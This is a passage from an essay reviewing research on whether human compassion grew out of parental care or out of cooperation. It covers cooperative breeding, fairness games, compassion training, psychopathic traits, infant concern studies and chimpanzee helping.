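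Gilbert answers that evolved rules have conditions. The full rule might be to help someone in distress unless that person is an enemy. The mother who attacks an intruder can still have the capacity to care, but the intruder doesn't activate it. Research that Gilbert cites found that people react less to the pain of someone from another group when the groups are competing, and that this difference is smaller when they are not. If Gilbert is right, ending a rivalry might let people feel concern for former rivals without first having to learn it.

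If this reply attributes every kind act to parental care and every unkind one to something that blocks it, no observation would count against the theory. But the reply does lead to a prediction that distinguishes the theory from the view that people learn to care by cooperating. Suppose two groups stop competing but do nothing together. Gilbert's view predicts that their members will become more willing to help each other's injured, while the learning view predicts little change until the groups start to share successes.

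Defenders can also say that human thought widens the range of signals that prompt care. A rat has to hear or smell a pup, but a person can read about a famine and imagine the children in it. Imagination doesn't guarantee compassion, though, since people can use it to find reasons why others deserve their suffering.

Early experience may also affect how widely people care. Kucerova and colleagues report that people who feel secure in close relationships tend to be more compassionate, including towards strangers. People who feel anxious in these relationships often notice a partner's distress but become upset, angry or preoccupied with themselves. This supports a version of the parental account in which being cared for helps people learn to care, although temperament that runs in families could partly explain the link.

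### Raising children together

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy suggests why care might have spread beyond parents and their young in humans in particular. Other apes leave infant care almost entirely to mothers, who keep their babies in nearly constant contact. In human societies, fathers, grandmothers and others provide, on average, about half of the care after early infancy. In *Mothers and Others*, Hrdy (2009) argues that this shared care, called cooperative breeding, shaped how people understand and respond to one another. Mothers with help could wean earlier and have their next child sooner, but only if other people were willing to feed, carry and watch children who weren't their own.

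Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, cite a survey of many species that concluded that cooperative breeding makes animals more inclined to help. The helpers needn't have kind motives, since many are relatives of the infant and in some species the group punishes those that don't help. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera think human helpers are harder to explain this way, because many are unrelated to the child and punishment doesn't seem to matter much.

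Cooperative breeding also meant that infants whose mothers sometimes left had to win the attention of less familiar adults, often in competition with brothers and sisters. Human babies smile at people from a distance at about six weeks and begin exchanging sounds and expressions with them at about two months. At around nine months they start showing things to others, and by about their first birthday they point at things just to share their interest. Ape infants don't naturally do these things with one another or with their mothers.

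Hawkes raised this early timing as an objection to the foraging theory, and Tomasello's group first replied that adult skills take time to mature. In 2017, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera called that answer inadequate because children develop the skills long before adulthood. But Hrdy's account doesn't explain language or social norms, since winning a babysitter's attention doesn't seem to require anything that complicated.

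Their solution combines the two theories. Skills that helped infants attract care "migrated up" into adulthood, because people who kept them worked together better as adults. Skills that helped adult foragers "migrated down" into childhood, because children who developed them early could use them with playmates and practise for adult life. Their example of the second process is running. If it first evolved to help adults stalk prey, it could appear earlier in life because it also helped children escape predators.

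The two ways of life would have supported each other. A mother with help raising her children could gather more food and share it with the helpers. Children who had charmed adults as infants later had to deal with other children as equals, without relying on an adult's authority or kindness. Those who were too timid got taken advantage of, and those too domineering risked being left out.

Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, argues that the account has trouble explaining how infants' skills could have come first. One difficulty is explaining what he calls reflexive metacognition, a basic ability to think about what someone else thinks about one's own thoughts. When a baby and an adult look at a dog together, each knows that the other knows they are sharing the experience. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera explain this as an infant's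 wish to share feelings combined with the understanding of others' goals that all great apes have. But Planer sees little or no evidence that other apes have the reflexive ability.

An experiment he cites shows how early it appears in children. Toddlers of 18 months pointed and whined for a toy. When the adult offered the right toy but acted as if they had asked for a different one, the toddlers often repeated or corrected the request. They didn't do so when the adult understood but refused. They seemed to want to be understood as well as to get the toy.

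The other problem is explaining why sharing attention brings people closer. Adults today feel closer to someone after sharing attention with them, so a baby benefits from doing it. But if babies were the first to have the skill, the adults around them couldn't yet have shared attention in the full sense, and it is hard to see why they would already have tended to bond over it. Planer thinks that tendency makes sense only for people who already worked together, because partners who attend to the same things can predict each other better.

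He therefore proposes the reverse order, in which adults first learned to share attention and goals because it helped them forage together, and genetic changes later made this easier. Babies who developed these skills sooner then attracted more care, so cooperative breeding lowered the age at which the skills appeared.

Planer's objections are strong, but they concern shared attention and mostly don't apply to parental care. A mother can pick up her crying baby without knowing that they both know it is crying. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera themselves say that attachment between infants and carers is older than the primates. Planer could be right that adults collaborated before babies learned to charm them, and parental care could still have supplied the feelings that the babies drew on. It remains uncertain how those feelings came to include unrelated adults. Hrdy's helpers don't settle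 the question, because someone who has spent years carrying other people's babies has practised caring for those who can't repay her but has also been cooperating with their mothers.

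## The view that cooperation and compassion are separate dispositions

Some researchers think people have one set of dispositions for dealing with partners and another for responding to suffering, and that neither develops from the other. Gilbert's account of caring, for example, treats cooperation as a separate motive. A woman who minds her neighbour's baby so that the neighbour will mind hers may also care about the baby, but that doesn't mean her cooperation produced her caring or the reverse.

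Cooperation is a kind of behaviour, so anyone who holds this view has to name the disposition behind it. People may cooperate strategically, because it benefits them, or out of fairness, because they think each partner should get a fair share, and both motives differ from compassion.

| | Strategic cooperation | Fairness | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What prompts it** | A chance to gain | Benefits or burdens to divide | Someone's suffering |
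| **What it aims at** | The cooperator's own advantage | A due share for each person | The sufferer's relief |
| **What ends it** | The partner stops being useful | Everyone has their share | The suffering is over |

### Shares and needs

Suppose Ruth and Tom paint a fence for £100, and Tom, who has a limp, does a quarter of the work. If fairness means dividing the money according to the work done, he should get £25. Ruth may feel sorry for him and give him £60, but he couldn't accuse her of cheating if she gave him only £25.

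Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that this sense of fairness evolved through partner choice. People lost partners if they claimed too much and lost out if they settled for too little, so selection favoured claiming a share that matched one's contribution. They treat sympathy as a separate disposition that can conflict with fairness. If they are right, partner choice could explain why Ruth offers Tom his £25 while leaving the other £35 unexplained.

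The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills make a similar distinction between exchange and communal relationships. In an exchange relationship, people give a benefit in return for a comparable one, while in a communal relationship they give because the other person needs it. If Tom drives his friend Ruth to hospital and she hands him the fare, he might be hurt, although a taxi driver would be pleased.

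The distinction is between rules, and the same two people can follow both. Brothers who share a flat may split the rent to the penny and still nurse each other through a fever. A relationship can also change from one kind to the other. The true friends that Tooby and Cosmides describe may have begun by trading favours and later stopped keeping count, so the two kinds of relationship could have different rules but a shared history.

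### Good manners and concern

If fairness and compassion are separate dispositions, they should predict different behaviour. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, tested this on 340 Americans recruited online. They used a questionnaire that divides agreeableness, a broad personality trait, into politeness and compassion. Politeness is the tendency to respect others and not take advantage of them, and compassion is the tendency to feel concern for them.

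Each participant first divided 10 points, worth 10 cents each, with an anonymous stranger who had no say. Participants then had 5 points of their own to spend in response to another player's division between two strangers. Half the participants could spend them to add to the recipient's total, and the other half could spend them to reduce the divider's. Each point spent changed the total by three.

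More polite people shared more, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between compassion and sharing was 0.13, and it fell to 0.03 once the researchers took politeness into account. The pattern reversed for compensating the recipient, which had a correlation of 0.27 with compassion and 0.11 with politeness. Compassion mattered most when the divider had given the recipient nothing, and it had no reliable effect when the shares were equal. Compassion was only weakly related to punishing the divider.

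Zhao and colleagues suggest that politeness may have evolved through exchanges between non-relatives, and compassion as an extension of parental care. If so, the cooperative theory could be right about politeness and the parental theory about compassion.

However, a correlation of 0.27 means that compassion accounted for only about 7% of the variation in compensation. The two traits were also far from independent, with a correlation of 0.54. The best predictor of how much people compensated a victim was how much they had shared when dividing the money themselves (0.42). Compensation is also partly about fairness, since it makes up for an unfair division, and the victim had missed out on at most 50 cents.

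An earlier pair of studies, *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, also found that politeness predicted how much people gave, while compassion had no effect when real money was involved. The paper warns that such impersonal games may not arouse compassion at all. These games can show that people share without compassion, but they are a poor test of what compassion does because nobody in them suffers.

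McCall, Steinbeis and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims*, studied meditators with an average of 40,000 hours of mental training. When someone treated them unfairly, they punished less than people who had never meditated, but they gave more to other victims. They seemed less concerned with enforcing fairness for themselves and more concerned with helping others. But people who choose to meditate for that long probably differ from most others before they start.

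### Training compassion without cooperation

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding who gets the training. In 2016, Anne Böckler, Anita Tusche and the neuroscientist Tania Singer began by working out which kinds of helpful behaviour go together. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures on which the same people tend to score high. One group contained measures of giving at one's own expense, another contained measures of paying to punish unfairness, and a third contained questionnaires in which people described themselves as helpful. The original model also had a group for strategic giving, which depends on whether it benefits the giver, but the researchers later said that this group needed further confirmation. The evidence is therefore weakest for strategic giving, the disposition that most needs separating from compassion.

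Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, studied 332 adults. Of these, 242 took one or more three-month courses and 90 had no training. One course taught attention to the present moment and the body, another cultivated gratitude, care and compassion, and a third taught people to take different perspectives on themselves and others. The compassion course involved about half an hour of practice a day. Participants played games for money, gave to charity and answered questionnaires before the training and after each course.

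Only the compassion course reliably increased giving, by 0.30 standard deviations compared with no training. Learning to take other people's perspectives did not, which fits Worley's view that understanding other minds isn't enough for compassion. Spending on punishment fell in every group, including the untrained one, and none of the courses affected it.

All three courses led people to describe themselves as more helpful, but how much their self-descriptions improved was almost unrelated to how much their giving increased (the correlation was −0.02). This is a reason for caution about studies like Zhao's that measure compassion with questionnaires.

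The results separate giving from punishing more clearly than they separate compassion from cooperation. The measures of giving included a trust game, in which players choose how much money to invest in a partner and might invest more because they expect a return. Giving and punishing weren't completely separate either, since people whose giving rose most also tended to cut back least on punishing, with a correlation of 0.25. The main analysis compared each course with no training rather than with the other courses, so it is weaker evidence that compassion training works better than perspective training.

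In another experiment, the comparison group practised memorising. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* reports that people who took a short compassion course helped other players in a treasure-hunting game more than this group did. Among those who took the course, the ones who practised for longer also gave more help to players who could not return it.

Loving-kindness meditation doesn't involve cooperation. Mascaro, Darcher and colleagues (2015) describe the practice in *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation*. People start by generating kind feelings towards themselves, then extend these to someone they love or someone in acute distress, then to someone neutral, and finally to someone they find difficult. The difficult person doesn't have to do anything in return, or even know about it.

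Adults can therefore become more compassionate without cooperating more. But before the training they had already spent decades being looked after by others and working with them, and they may be building on concern they learned in one of those ways. None of the courses trained people to cooperate, so the experiments can't show whether training in cooperation would have worked as well.

### One choice, two motives

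In an experiment published in *Science* in 2016, Grit Hein, the economist Ernst Fehr and three colleagues looked for differences in the brain that would distinguish motives leading to the same choice, as Ruth's and Daniel's do.

They gave each of 34 people one of two motives for being generous. In the empathy group, 18 participants watched a partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, 16 participants had a partner who gave up money to spare them from shocks. The partners were actors, and participants in both groups received the same number of shocks. Each participant also had a neutral partner who did neither. In a brain scanner, participants then repeatedly chose between an option that gave them more money and one that gave a partner more.

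Both motives made people more generous than they were to the neutral partner, by about the same amount. The same brain regions were active in both groups, and the researchers could not reliably tell from activity in these regions which motive a person had. So they estimated how strongly activity in each region influenced activity in the others. They trained a computer program on these estimates and used it to predict the motives of people whose data had been left out of the training.

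The program was right for about 68% of the 34 people, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 77% when it used only the three most informative of the seven estimates. The most informative estimate was of the influence of the anterior insula, which responds to one's own and other people's pain, on the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. This influence was positive in the reciprocity group and slightly negative in the empathy group.

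Hein and colleagues also compared people who had been generous to the neutral partner with people who had not. Seeing a partner in pain made the less generous people give more, but receiving a kindness did not. Among the more generous people, it was the other way round. If compassion were a later stage of reciprocity, it would be odd to find people who respond to suffering but not to favours. But each group in these comparisons had only seven to nine people.

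Even if the brain patterns are real, the program may have detected what people remembered or felt rather than their motives, because one group had just watched someone suffer and the other had just been spared some suffering. In the reciprocity group, for example, the insula's influence on the striatum was stronger in people who liked their partner more.

In the experiment, reciprocity also meant answering kindness with kindness, so the comparison was between compassion and something closer to gratitude than to strategy. If Rawls is right about how people respond to goodwill, participants who grew fond of a partner after the partner spared them pain may have been starting to move from cooperation to care.

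*The bright and dark sides of egoism* makes a more direct comparison with self-interest. It reanalyses an experiment in which people helped out of empathy, with or without a cash bonus. Without the bonus, people showed more activity in brain regions associated with sharing another's pain. With it, they showed more in a region associated with understanding other minds and overcoming selfish impulses. This suggests that a selfish motive can change how the brain processes empathy, as well as adding a reason to help. The reanalysis used data from only 31 people and a lenient statistical threshold, so the result needs to be replicated.

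### Cooperating with little concern for others

Many people have psychopathic traits to some degree without being criminals or having a clinical disorder. Psychologists distinguish primary psychopathy, which involves callousness, lack of guilt and a readiness to manipulate others, from secondary psychopathy, which involves impulsive and antisocial behavior. If people needed compassion to cooperate, those high in primary psychopathy should be poor partners for everyone, but if the two dispositions are separate, they should still cooperate with partners who are useful to them.

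Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, tested this by letting students talk before an unexpected one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, describe the same experiment in more detail. The 105 students talked for ten minutes in groups of three strangers. Each then decided, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or transfer it, which doubled it to $6. They transferred it in 66% of these decisions.

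Students with more callous traits were less likely to cooperate with people who had interrupted them often. The same was true with people with whom they had found no common ground, such as a shared acquaintance or the same subject of study. Gervais and colleagues interpret both as signs of a low-value partner, since students who have nothing in common are less likely to meet again. On this interpretation, callous people defect selectively, when losing the relationship would matter little to them.

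That is how Ruth would behave, and it suggests that concern makes cooperation depend less on a partner's value. But the choices were confidential and the game was played only once, so someone who perfectly calculated their own gain would have kept the $3 every time. The callous students who cooperated may have been following a habit that usually works, or they may have liked people who shared their interests. Frequent interruptions might also have made them angry, regardless of the partner's value.

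After ten minutes of small talk, the students could not predict who would defect on them, which is a problem for Frank's theory that people benefit from sincere emotions because others can recognise those emotions. But earlier experiments found that people could predict defection better than chance, including one by Frank and colleagues in which players talked for half an hour. Ten minutes of small talk is also a much weaker test than years of friendship. Still, if people can't easily see concern, partner choice would reward cooperative behaviour more than the concern behind it, and selection could have favoured one without the other.

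Other research less consistently supports the view that callous people cooperate selectively. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people high in primary psychopathy offered strangers less money in hypothetical games, even when the stranger could punish a low offer. They also tended to offer less to a friend. In *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, convicted primary psychopaths were more likely than others to reject unfair offers even though rejecting an offer meant getting nothing, which is hard to explain as cool calculation.

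Results also vary when players meet repeatedly. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that one of the first studies found that highly psychopathic men did not defect more, while later studies of men, including prisoners, linked psychopathy to less cooperation. *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?*, a study of 314 people, found that people who lacked self-restraint were worse at sustaining cooperation, but found no effect on how much they cooperated overall.

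*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) compared 31 men with high psychopathy scores and 29 with low scores, selected from 448 students. Each man played 40 rounds with the same partner. The researchers expected the high-psychopathy men to defect more often, but they didn't. They won an average of 73 points and the low-psychopathy men won 74, while two players who cooperated in every round would have won 100 each. High-psychopathy men did better against low-psychopathy men than against each other. But a point was worth only one cent, so the men had little to gain by exploiting a partner, and the high-psychopathy group was only the top quarter of ordinary students.

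On balance, a person can cooperate with little concern for others, though perhaps less dependably. The separate-dispositions view also requires that people can feel concern without cooperating much. Batson's experiments on shared funds offer some evidence for this, since participants who felt for one member of a group sometimes gave to that person at the group's expense.

### What adults can reveal about origins

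Compassion could be distinct from cooperation in adults and still have developed from it.

Correlations are a poor guide to origins because they only describe how people differ. Handwriting and piano playing both depend on finger control, but a neat writer may play the piano badly. Nearly everyone has enough control for both, so differences between people depend mostly on practice. Similarly, almost everyone might learn to care by cooperating with others in childhood, and later experience might make some people fair and others compassionate. Conversely, compassion and politeness could have separate origins and still correlate in adults because the same parents encourage both.

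The research on psychopathic traits is even less decisive. If compassion grows out of cooperation, we would expect some people to learn to cooperate but never develop compassion. Both views therefore predict that some callous people will cooperate with useful partners. It would be more informative to find someone who had never been able to cooperate but still felt ordinary compassion.

It would count against a common origin in childhood if children who had little chance to do things with others still responded normally to other people's distress. It would also count against one if some early brain damage prevented children from learning to cooperate but left their compassion intact, while damage elsewhere did the opposite. Damage in adulthood would be weaker evidence, because an adult may no longer need whatever first produced compassion.

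The strongest evidence against a common evolutionary origin would be concern for suffering in species whose ancestors had never cooperated, especially if that concern depended on brain mechanisms those species share with humans. Twin studies can show whether the same genes influence both cooperation and compassion, but they detect only genes that vary between people. If selection had given everyone the same genes for turning cooperation into care, a twin study would miss them.

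## Which appears first in children and in other animals

Young children have spent much less time than adults being looked after and working with others, so studying them is a better test of whether compassion depends on either experience. The rival views also differ on whether cooperation or compassion should appear first in children and other animals.

If children learn to care by cooperating, they should join in activities with others before they show much concern for anyone's distress. If caring began with parents and their young, babies might show concern long before they are useful partners, and animals that raise young but seldom work together might show it too. If cooperation and compassion are separate, either could come first, and a child who develops one early may develop the other late. If people help only for their own benefit, children should lose interest in helping when someone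 else gets the credit. The theory that care evolved through joint foraging predicts little about babies, since such care might now be innate, but concern for partners should be strongest in species whose members depend on each other.

### Concern and helping in the first 18 months

In *Caring babies* (2020), Davidov, Paz and colleagues followed 165 infants in Jerusalem from three to 18 months of age. At each visit, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, the baby's mother pretended to hurt her finger, and the baby watched a video of another baby crying. Coders rated the baby's concern from 0 to 3, using signs such as a furrowed brow, a sad tone of voice or leaning towards the victim. For comparison, they also rated reactions to two calm scenes at three and six months: the mother reading aloud from a science textbook and a video of a baby babbling.

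In *Early empathy development*, Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at nine and 18 months with 44 infants from farming villages in Uganda and 49 from in or near York, England. In the comparison scene, the adult had the same accident but stayed calm and ignored the baby.

Other experiments gave children practical problems to solve for someone who wasn't in pain. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 18-month-old children with ten such problems. For example, a man dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or bumped into closed cabinet doors with his arms full. He never rewarded or praised the children for helping. In a control version, he threw the marker down on purpose to see whether children would pick it up anyway.

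Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, gave 24 younger children six of these problems and two joint tasks. In one joint task, a child and an adult held opposite sides of a small trampoline to bounce a wooden block on it. In the other, one person had to push up a cylinder and hold it there while their partner took out an object.

| Age | Situation | What the children did |
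|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | Someone in distress | Concern averaged 0.64, compared with 0.25 in calm scenes; nobody helped or comforted |
| **6 months** | Someone in distress | Concern averaged 1.02, compared with 0.27; nobody helped or comforted |
| **9 months** | Mother in pain (Uganda and UK) | Concerned faces, and occasional comforting |
| **12 months** | Someone in distress | 14% helped or comforted |
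| **14 months** | Practical problems | 18 of 24 helped at least once, but reliably only when the adult was reaching for something |
| **14 months** | Joint tasks | 15 of 24 played on the trampoline; 8 of 24 managed to push up the cylinder for the adult |
| **18 months** | Someone in distress | 41% helped or comforted |
| **18 months** | Practical problems | 22 of 24 helped at least once, and the group helped reliably in 6 of the 10 tasks |

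These results seem to count against the view that children learn to care by cooperating, because concern appears about a year before children can do much with a partner. But babies begin exchanging smiles and sounds with adults at about two months. If that counts as cooperation, it starts only a few weeks before the earliest sign of concern.

The ages at which these behaviors appear also depend on what babies can physically do. A three-month-old can frown at someone's pain but can't pat them on the back. Even older children don't always act on their concern. In Davidov's study, 18-month-olds looked no more concerned for their mothers than for the experimenter, but 37% helped or comforted their mothers and only 10% helped or comforted the experimenter.

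Children of the same age helped the man with the marker, whom they had just met, in about five seconds on average. They may simply have found it easier to see what he needed. But he wasn't suffering, so picking up his marker shows care at most, not compassion.

The Ugandan and British children developed in much the same way, although their lives were very different. In the Ugandan villages, several generations often share a household, and other people, including older children, commonly help look after babies. The main difference in the children's behaviour was that the Ugandan children were more likely to comfort someone after an explicit cue that she needed it. Growing up with more carers therefore doesn't seem to make children show concern much sooner, though the study didn't test whether differences between individual families mattered.

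### Are babies concerned or only stirred up?

A furrowed brow can also mean surprise, and a sad face may mean the baby has become distressed by the other person's distress without caring about her. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry. The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought infants felt only this kind of distress in their first year, because they couldn't yet tell another person's distress from their own. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites experiments that count against part of his explanation, since infants could distinguish recordings of their own cries from another baby's.

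Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, thought Davidov's calm scenes were the wrong comparison. A crying adult is more exciting than one reading a textbook, so babies might react to her without any concern. The researchers therefore compared 127 infants' reactions to an experimenter in pain with their reactions to an experimenter laughing loudly at a book for a minute, using Davidov's rating scheme. Adding up the changes they estimated between visits gives these average concern scores.

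| Age | Experimenter crying | Experimenter laughing |
|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| **10 months** | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| **14 months** | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| **18 months** | 1.22 | 0.07 |

Paulus and colleagues conclude that real concern emerges in the second year. At six months, babies who scored higher on concern also tended to be more distressed, which suggests that the ratings partly measured the babies' own distress. Until 18 months, babies who looked concerned for the experimenter were not especially likely to look concerned for their mothers.

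However, the six-month-olds did react differently to crying and laughing, by a small but statistically reliable margin. On the same scale, Davidov's six-month-olds averaged 1.13 when the experimenter cried, more than three times the score in the later study. One possible reason is that Davidov's experimenter sat down in front of the baby, while the other experimenter hurt her foot about two metres away.

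Davidov's group also guarded against coders seeing concern because they expected it. One coder watched silent videos of six-month-olds without knowing what the babies were looking at, and saw much more concern when someone was in distress. This shows that the babies' faces changed, but not why. In the same study, 69% of three-month-olds smiled at least once while someone was crying. Some seemed confused, while others seemed to be trying to get a friendly response from the person crying.

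Davidov and colleagues found that babies who showed more concern at three to six months were more likely to try to help at 18 months. They think early concern motivates later helping. Paulus and colleagues accept the link but suggest that babies who are easily stirred by other people later turn that arousal into concern. The link fits both explanations, so it can't show when concern begins.

The later date would fit much better with the view that children learn to care by cooperating, because 14-month-olds already play simple games with adults. But Paulus explains this learning differently. According to *Developmental psychology*, a statement from his university, LMU Munich, children learn to handle negative emotions from caregivers who respond to them with concern, and then do the same for others. This is closer to Rawls's idea that children first learn to love from parents who love them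 than to the idea that they learn to care through cooperation.

The statement also includes the claim that concern is not innate, which the study can't show. Babies with more sensitive mothers showed a larger increase in concern for the experimenter between 10 and 14 months. But sensitivity alone did not predict the increase over the other two intervals, or any increase in concern for the mother. Mothers also pass on genes, so the link between their sensitivity and their babies' concern may be partly genetic.

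### What toddlers want when they help

A toddler who hands a man a marker might want him to have it, or might want his thanks or company. One way to find out is to have someone else help the man. The toddler should be satisfied if the goal was for him to have the marker, but disappointed if it was to get the credit.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) used this test on two-year-olds in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*. They measured how far the children's pupils widened, a sign of arousal. The children's arousal was similar whether they or someone else helped the person, but it stayed higher if nobody did. Batson found something similar in adults with high empathy, whose mood improved even when a victim escaped the shocks by chance.

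In *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016), Hepach, Vaish and colleagues tested whether children were bothered by another person's need or only by the mess. The 64 children became more aroused when an adult responded to another adult's need in the wrong way, but not in a comparison where no one was in need. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, children with wider pupils were quicker to help. Toddlers also don't seem to need an audience. In *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), they helped even when the person they were helping couldn't see them.

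These experiments make it unlikely that two-year-olds help mainly for praise or reputation. They are weaker evidence against the egoist view that children help to calm themselves down. Wide pupils show that a child is aroused, and a child who finds it unpleasant to watch someone struggle would relax when the struggle ended, whoever ended it. Batson tested this possibility in adults by letting them leave. A similar test for toddlers would have to compare children who could easily turn to something else with children who couldn't.

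The psychologists Audun Dahl and Markus Paulus explain the earliest helping differently. They propose that infants first become interested in other people and like doing things with them, and that a genuine wish to help develops in the second year. Toddlers willingly join in with sweeping and tidying, and a one-year-old might hand over a marker just to join in too. Warneken and Tomasello's control scenes only partly rule this out. The children seldom returned a marker that the man had thrown away, but a man reaching for a marker also gives them a more enjoyable activity to join than a man who has finished with it.

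Hepach's results are harder to explain by a wish to join in, because a child with that wish gains nothing when somebody else hands over the object. But those children were two years old, and much of the disagreement is about children of 12 to 18 months. Both sides could be right if children begin by helping for fun and later come to want the other person to succeed. That would be an early case of what Allport called functional autonomy, in which a motive outlasts the one it grew from.

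Encouragement by adults may have a similar role. Warneken and Tomasello thought that 18-month-olds were too young to have had much verbal encouragement to help, but Dahl and colleagues reported in 2017 that explicit support from adults increased simple helping in younger infants. Among two-year-olds, neither instructions nor praise increased practical helping in experiments, at least at the time. This fits Celia Brownell and colleagues' suggestion that children become helpful of their own accord by the end of their second year. Adults might therefore help to start a habit that children keep up for their own reasons.

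*A New Look at Children's Prosocial Motivation*, a review of three experiments, argues that toddlers' concern for others evolved from people's concern for those they depended on. The experiments don't test this evolutionary claim, because toddlers would react the same way if their concern had evolved from parental care.

### Playing together and expecting something back

Whether cooperation appears early in childhood depends on the kind of cooperation. Children enjoy joint play very early. In one experiment, an adult stopped in the middle of a joint task, and 16 of the 21 children aged 14 months who had got that far signalled to him at least once, for example by moving the trampoline towards him. *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, reports that every child aged 18 to 24 months did so.

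These partners were adults who knew what they were doing. Children become able to cooperate with each other later. In one test, a child had to work a spring-loaded handle so that another child could reach some toys. One-year-olds couldn't do it, 18-month-olds succeeded only by accident, and children aged two and older managed it repeatedly. In another task, children could not reliably cooperate until they were over three.

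Strategic cooperation seems to come later still. A child has to work out what a kind act now will bring in the future. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera cite a 2012 experiment in which five-year-olds tried to manage their reputations. Children of 21 to 24 months already consider whether someone has been friendly, helpful or trustworthy when deciding whether to help. But they can do this without expecting anything in return. They may just like people who are kind, as Rawls would predict.

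Toddlers help strangers about three years before the age at which that experiment found children protecting their reputations, so they do not seem to start by cooperating for their own gain and only gradually come to care about their partners. Simpler tests might find strategic behaviour earlier, but they would have to find it much earlier to reverse the order. The timeline is less of a problem for the idea that people learn to feel for others through shared success, as Ben the fisherman did. A child who laughs with her father each time the block bounces has that kind of experience well before she can plan an exchange of favours.

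If joint play taught children to help, we might expect the children who are best at it to help the most. Warneken and Tomasello found no significant link between skill at joint play and helping at 14 months. The closest to significance was a correlation of 0.35 between helping and skill at pushing up the cylinder. But with only 24 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant by the usual standard, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

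### Chimpanzees and other primates

Warneken and Tomasello's 2006 study also included three young human-raised chimpanzees. A familiar caretaker gave each chimpanzee up to 13 chances to hand her something. When she was reaching for the objects, the three handed over 5, 10 and 9, compared with 0, 3 and 0 when she wasn't. They did not reliably help with other kinds of problem. Nobody had trained them to fetch things, but people had rewarded them for handing over objects they were already holding, which may have made this kind of help easier.

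When Warneken and colleagues invited three young chimpanzees to join in cooperative activities, the chimpanzees took no interest in the social games. None ever tried to get the human partner to start again after a pause.

Chimpanzees are much less generous with food. Tomasello and colleagues describe two experiments in which chimpanzees pulled in food for themselves and did not care whether a companion got some too. In a similar test, two-year-old children preferred the option that also fed their companion. Chimpanzees sometimes help each other reach food, but only when the helper has no chance of getting it.

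Chimpanzees can cooperate well when it benefits them. In one experiment, two chimpanzees had to pull on a rope together to bring in a board with food on it. Pairs often succeeded when there was a pile of food at each end. When there was one pile in the middle, the dominant animal often took everything, and over time the other stopped cooperating. Three-year-old children cooperated readily in both cases. Chimpanzees also prefer partners they have succeeded with before, which is a simple form of partner choice.

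Group hunting is the most elaborate example. In the Taï Forest in West Africa, Boesch and Boesch described hunts in which one chimpanzee drove a monkey through the trees, others blocked its escape and another lay in ambush. Usually all the hunters get some meat, but they get it by harassing the one who caught the monkey, and those who harass him most get the most. He lets them have it because he can't defend a whole carcass against a hungry crowd. He favours his allies somewhat, but rank has more influence on who eats. The hunters benefit one another without any obvious sign that one wants another to be fed.

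Chimpanzees may care about one another to some extent. The primatologist Frans de Waal distinguishes between catching another's emotion, feeling concern for them and taking their perspective, and he thinks great apes can do the first two. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that chimpanzees' willingness to help, which appears when the object is a marker, may be hidden when they compete for food. But Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera cite research in which young children gave extra help to someone who had been harmed, while apes did not. Chimpanzees may therefore help others without feeling much sympathy for them.

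Toddlers love joint games and help strangers before they show much sign of strategy, so children seem able to become helpful without first learning to trade favors. Chimpanzees choose useful partners and will hand a familiar person what she is reaching for, but the few that researchers have tested weren't interested in joint games. If those few are typical, an ape can become somewhat helpful without enjoying shared play.

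Shared infant care might explain why humans help more. Marmosets and tamarins also share the care of their young, and in one experiment tamarins sometimes pulled food within another's reach. This fits Burkart and van Schaik's conclusion, from a survey of many species, that shared care makes animals more motivated to help. But bonobos are more tolerant around food than chimpanzees and share it more readily, even though mothers in both species raise their infants almost alone, so shared infant care can't explain that difference. Tolerating a companion at the same food is also very different from caring about her welfare.

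### What the order can show

A cause can't come after its effect, so knowing whether cooperation or concern appears first is more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving them. If three-month-olds really feel concern, people don't need to have worked with a partner towards a shared goal before they can feel it. Cooperation could still make concern stronger or extend it to more people. If concern begins at 14 months instead, cooperation could have helped to produce it, but so could a better memory, a better understanding of other people, or a year of being comforted.

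Traits can also appear in a different order in childhood than they did in evolution. Our ancestors walked upright long before their brains grew large, but a human baby's brain is bigger than an adult chimpanzee's before the baby can walk. Even if babies now show concern before they can cooperate, concern for partners could have evolved first in adults, and selection could later have made it appear in infancy. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera suggest that this happened with some of the skills of adult foragers.

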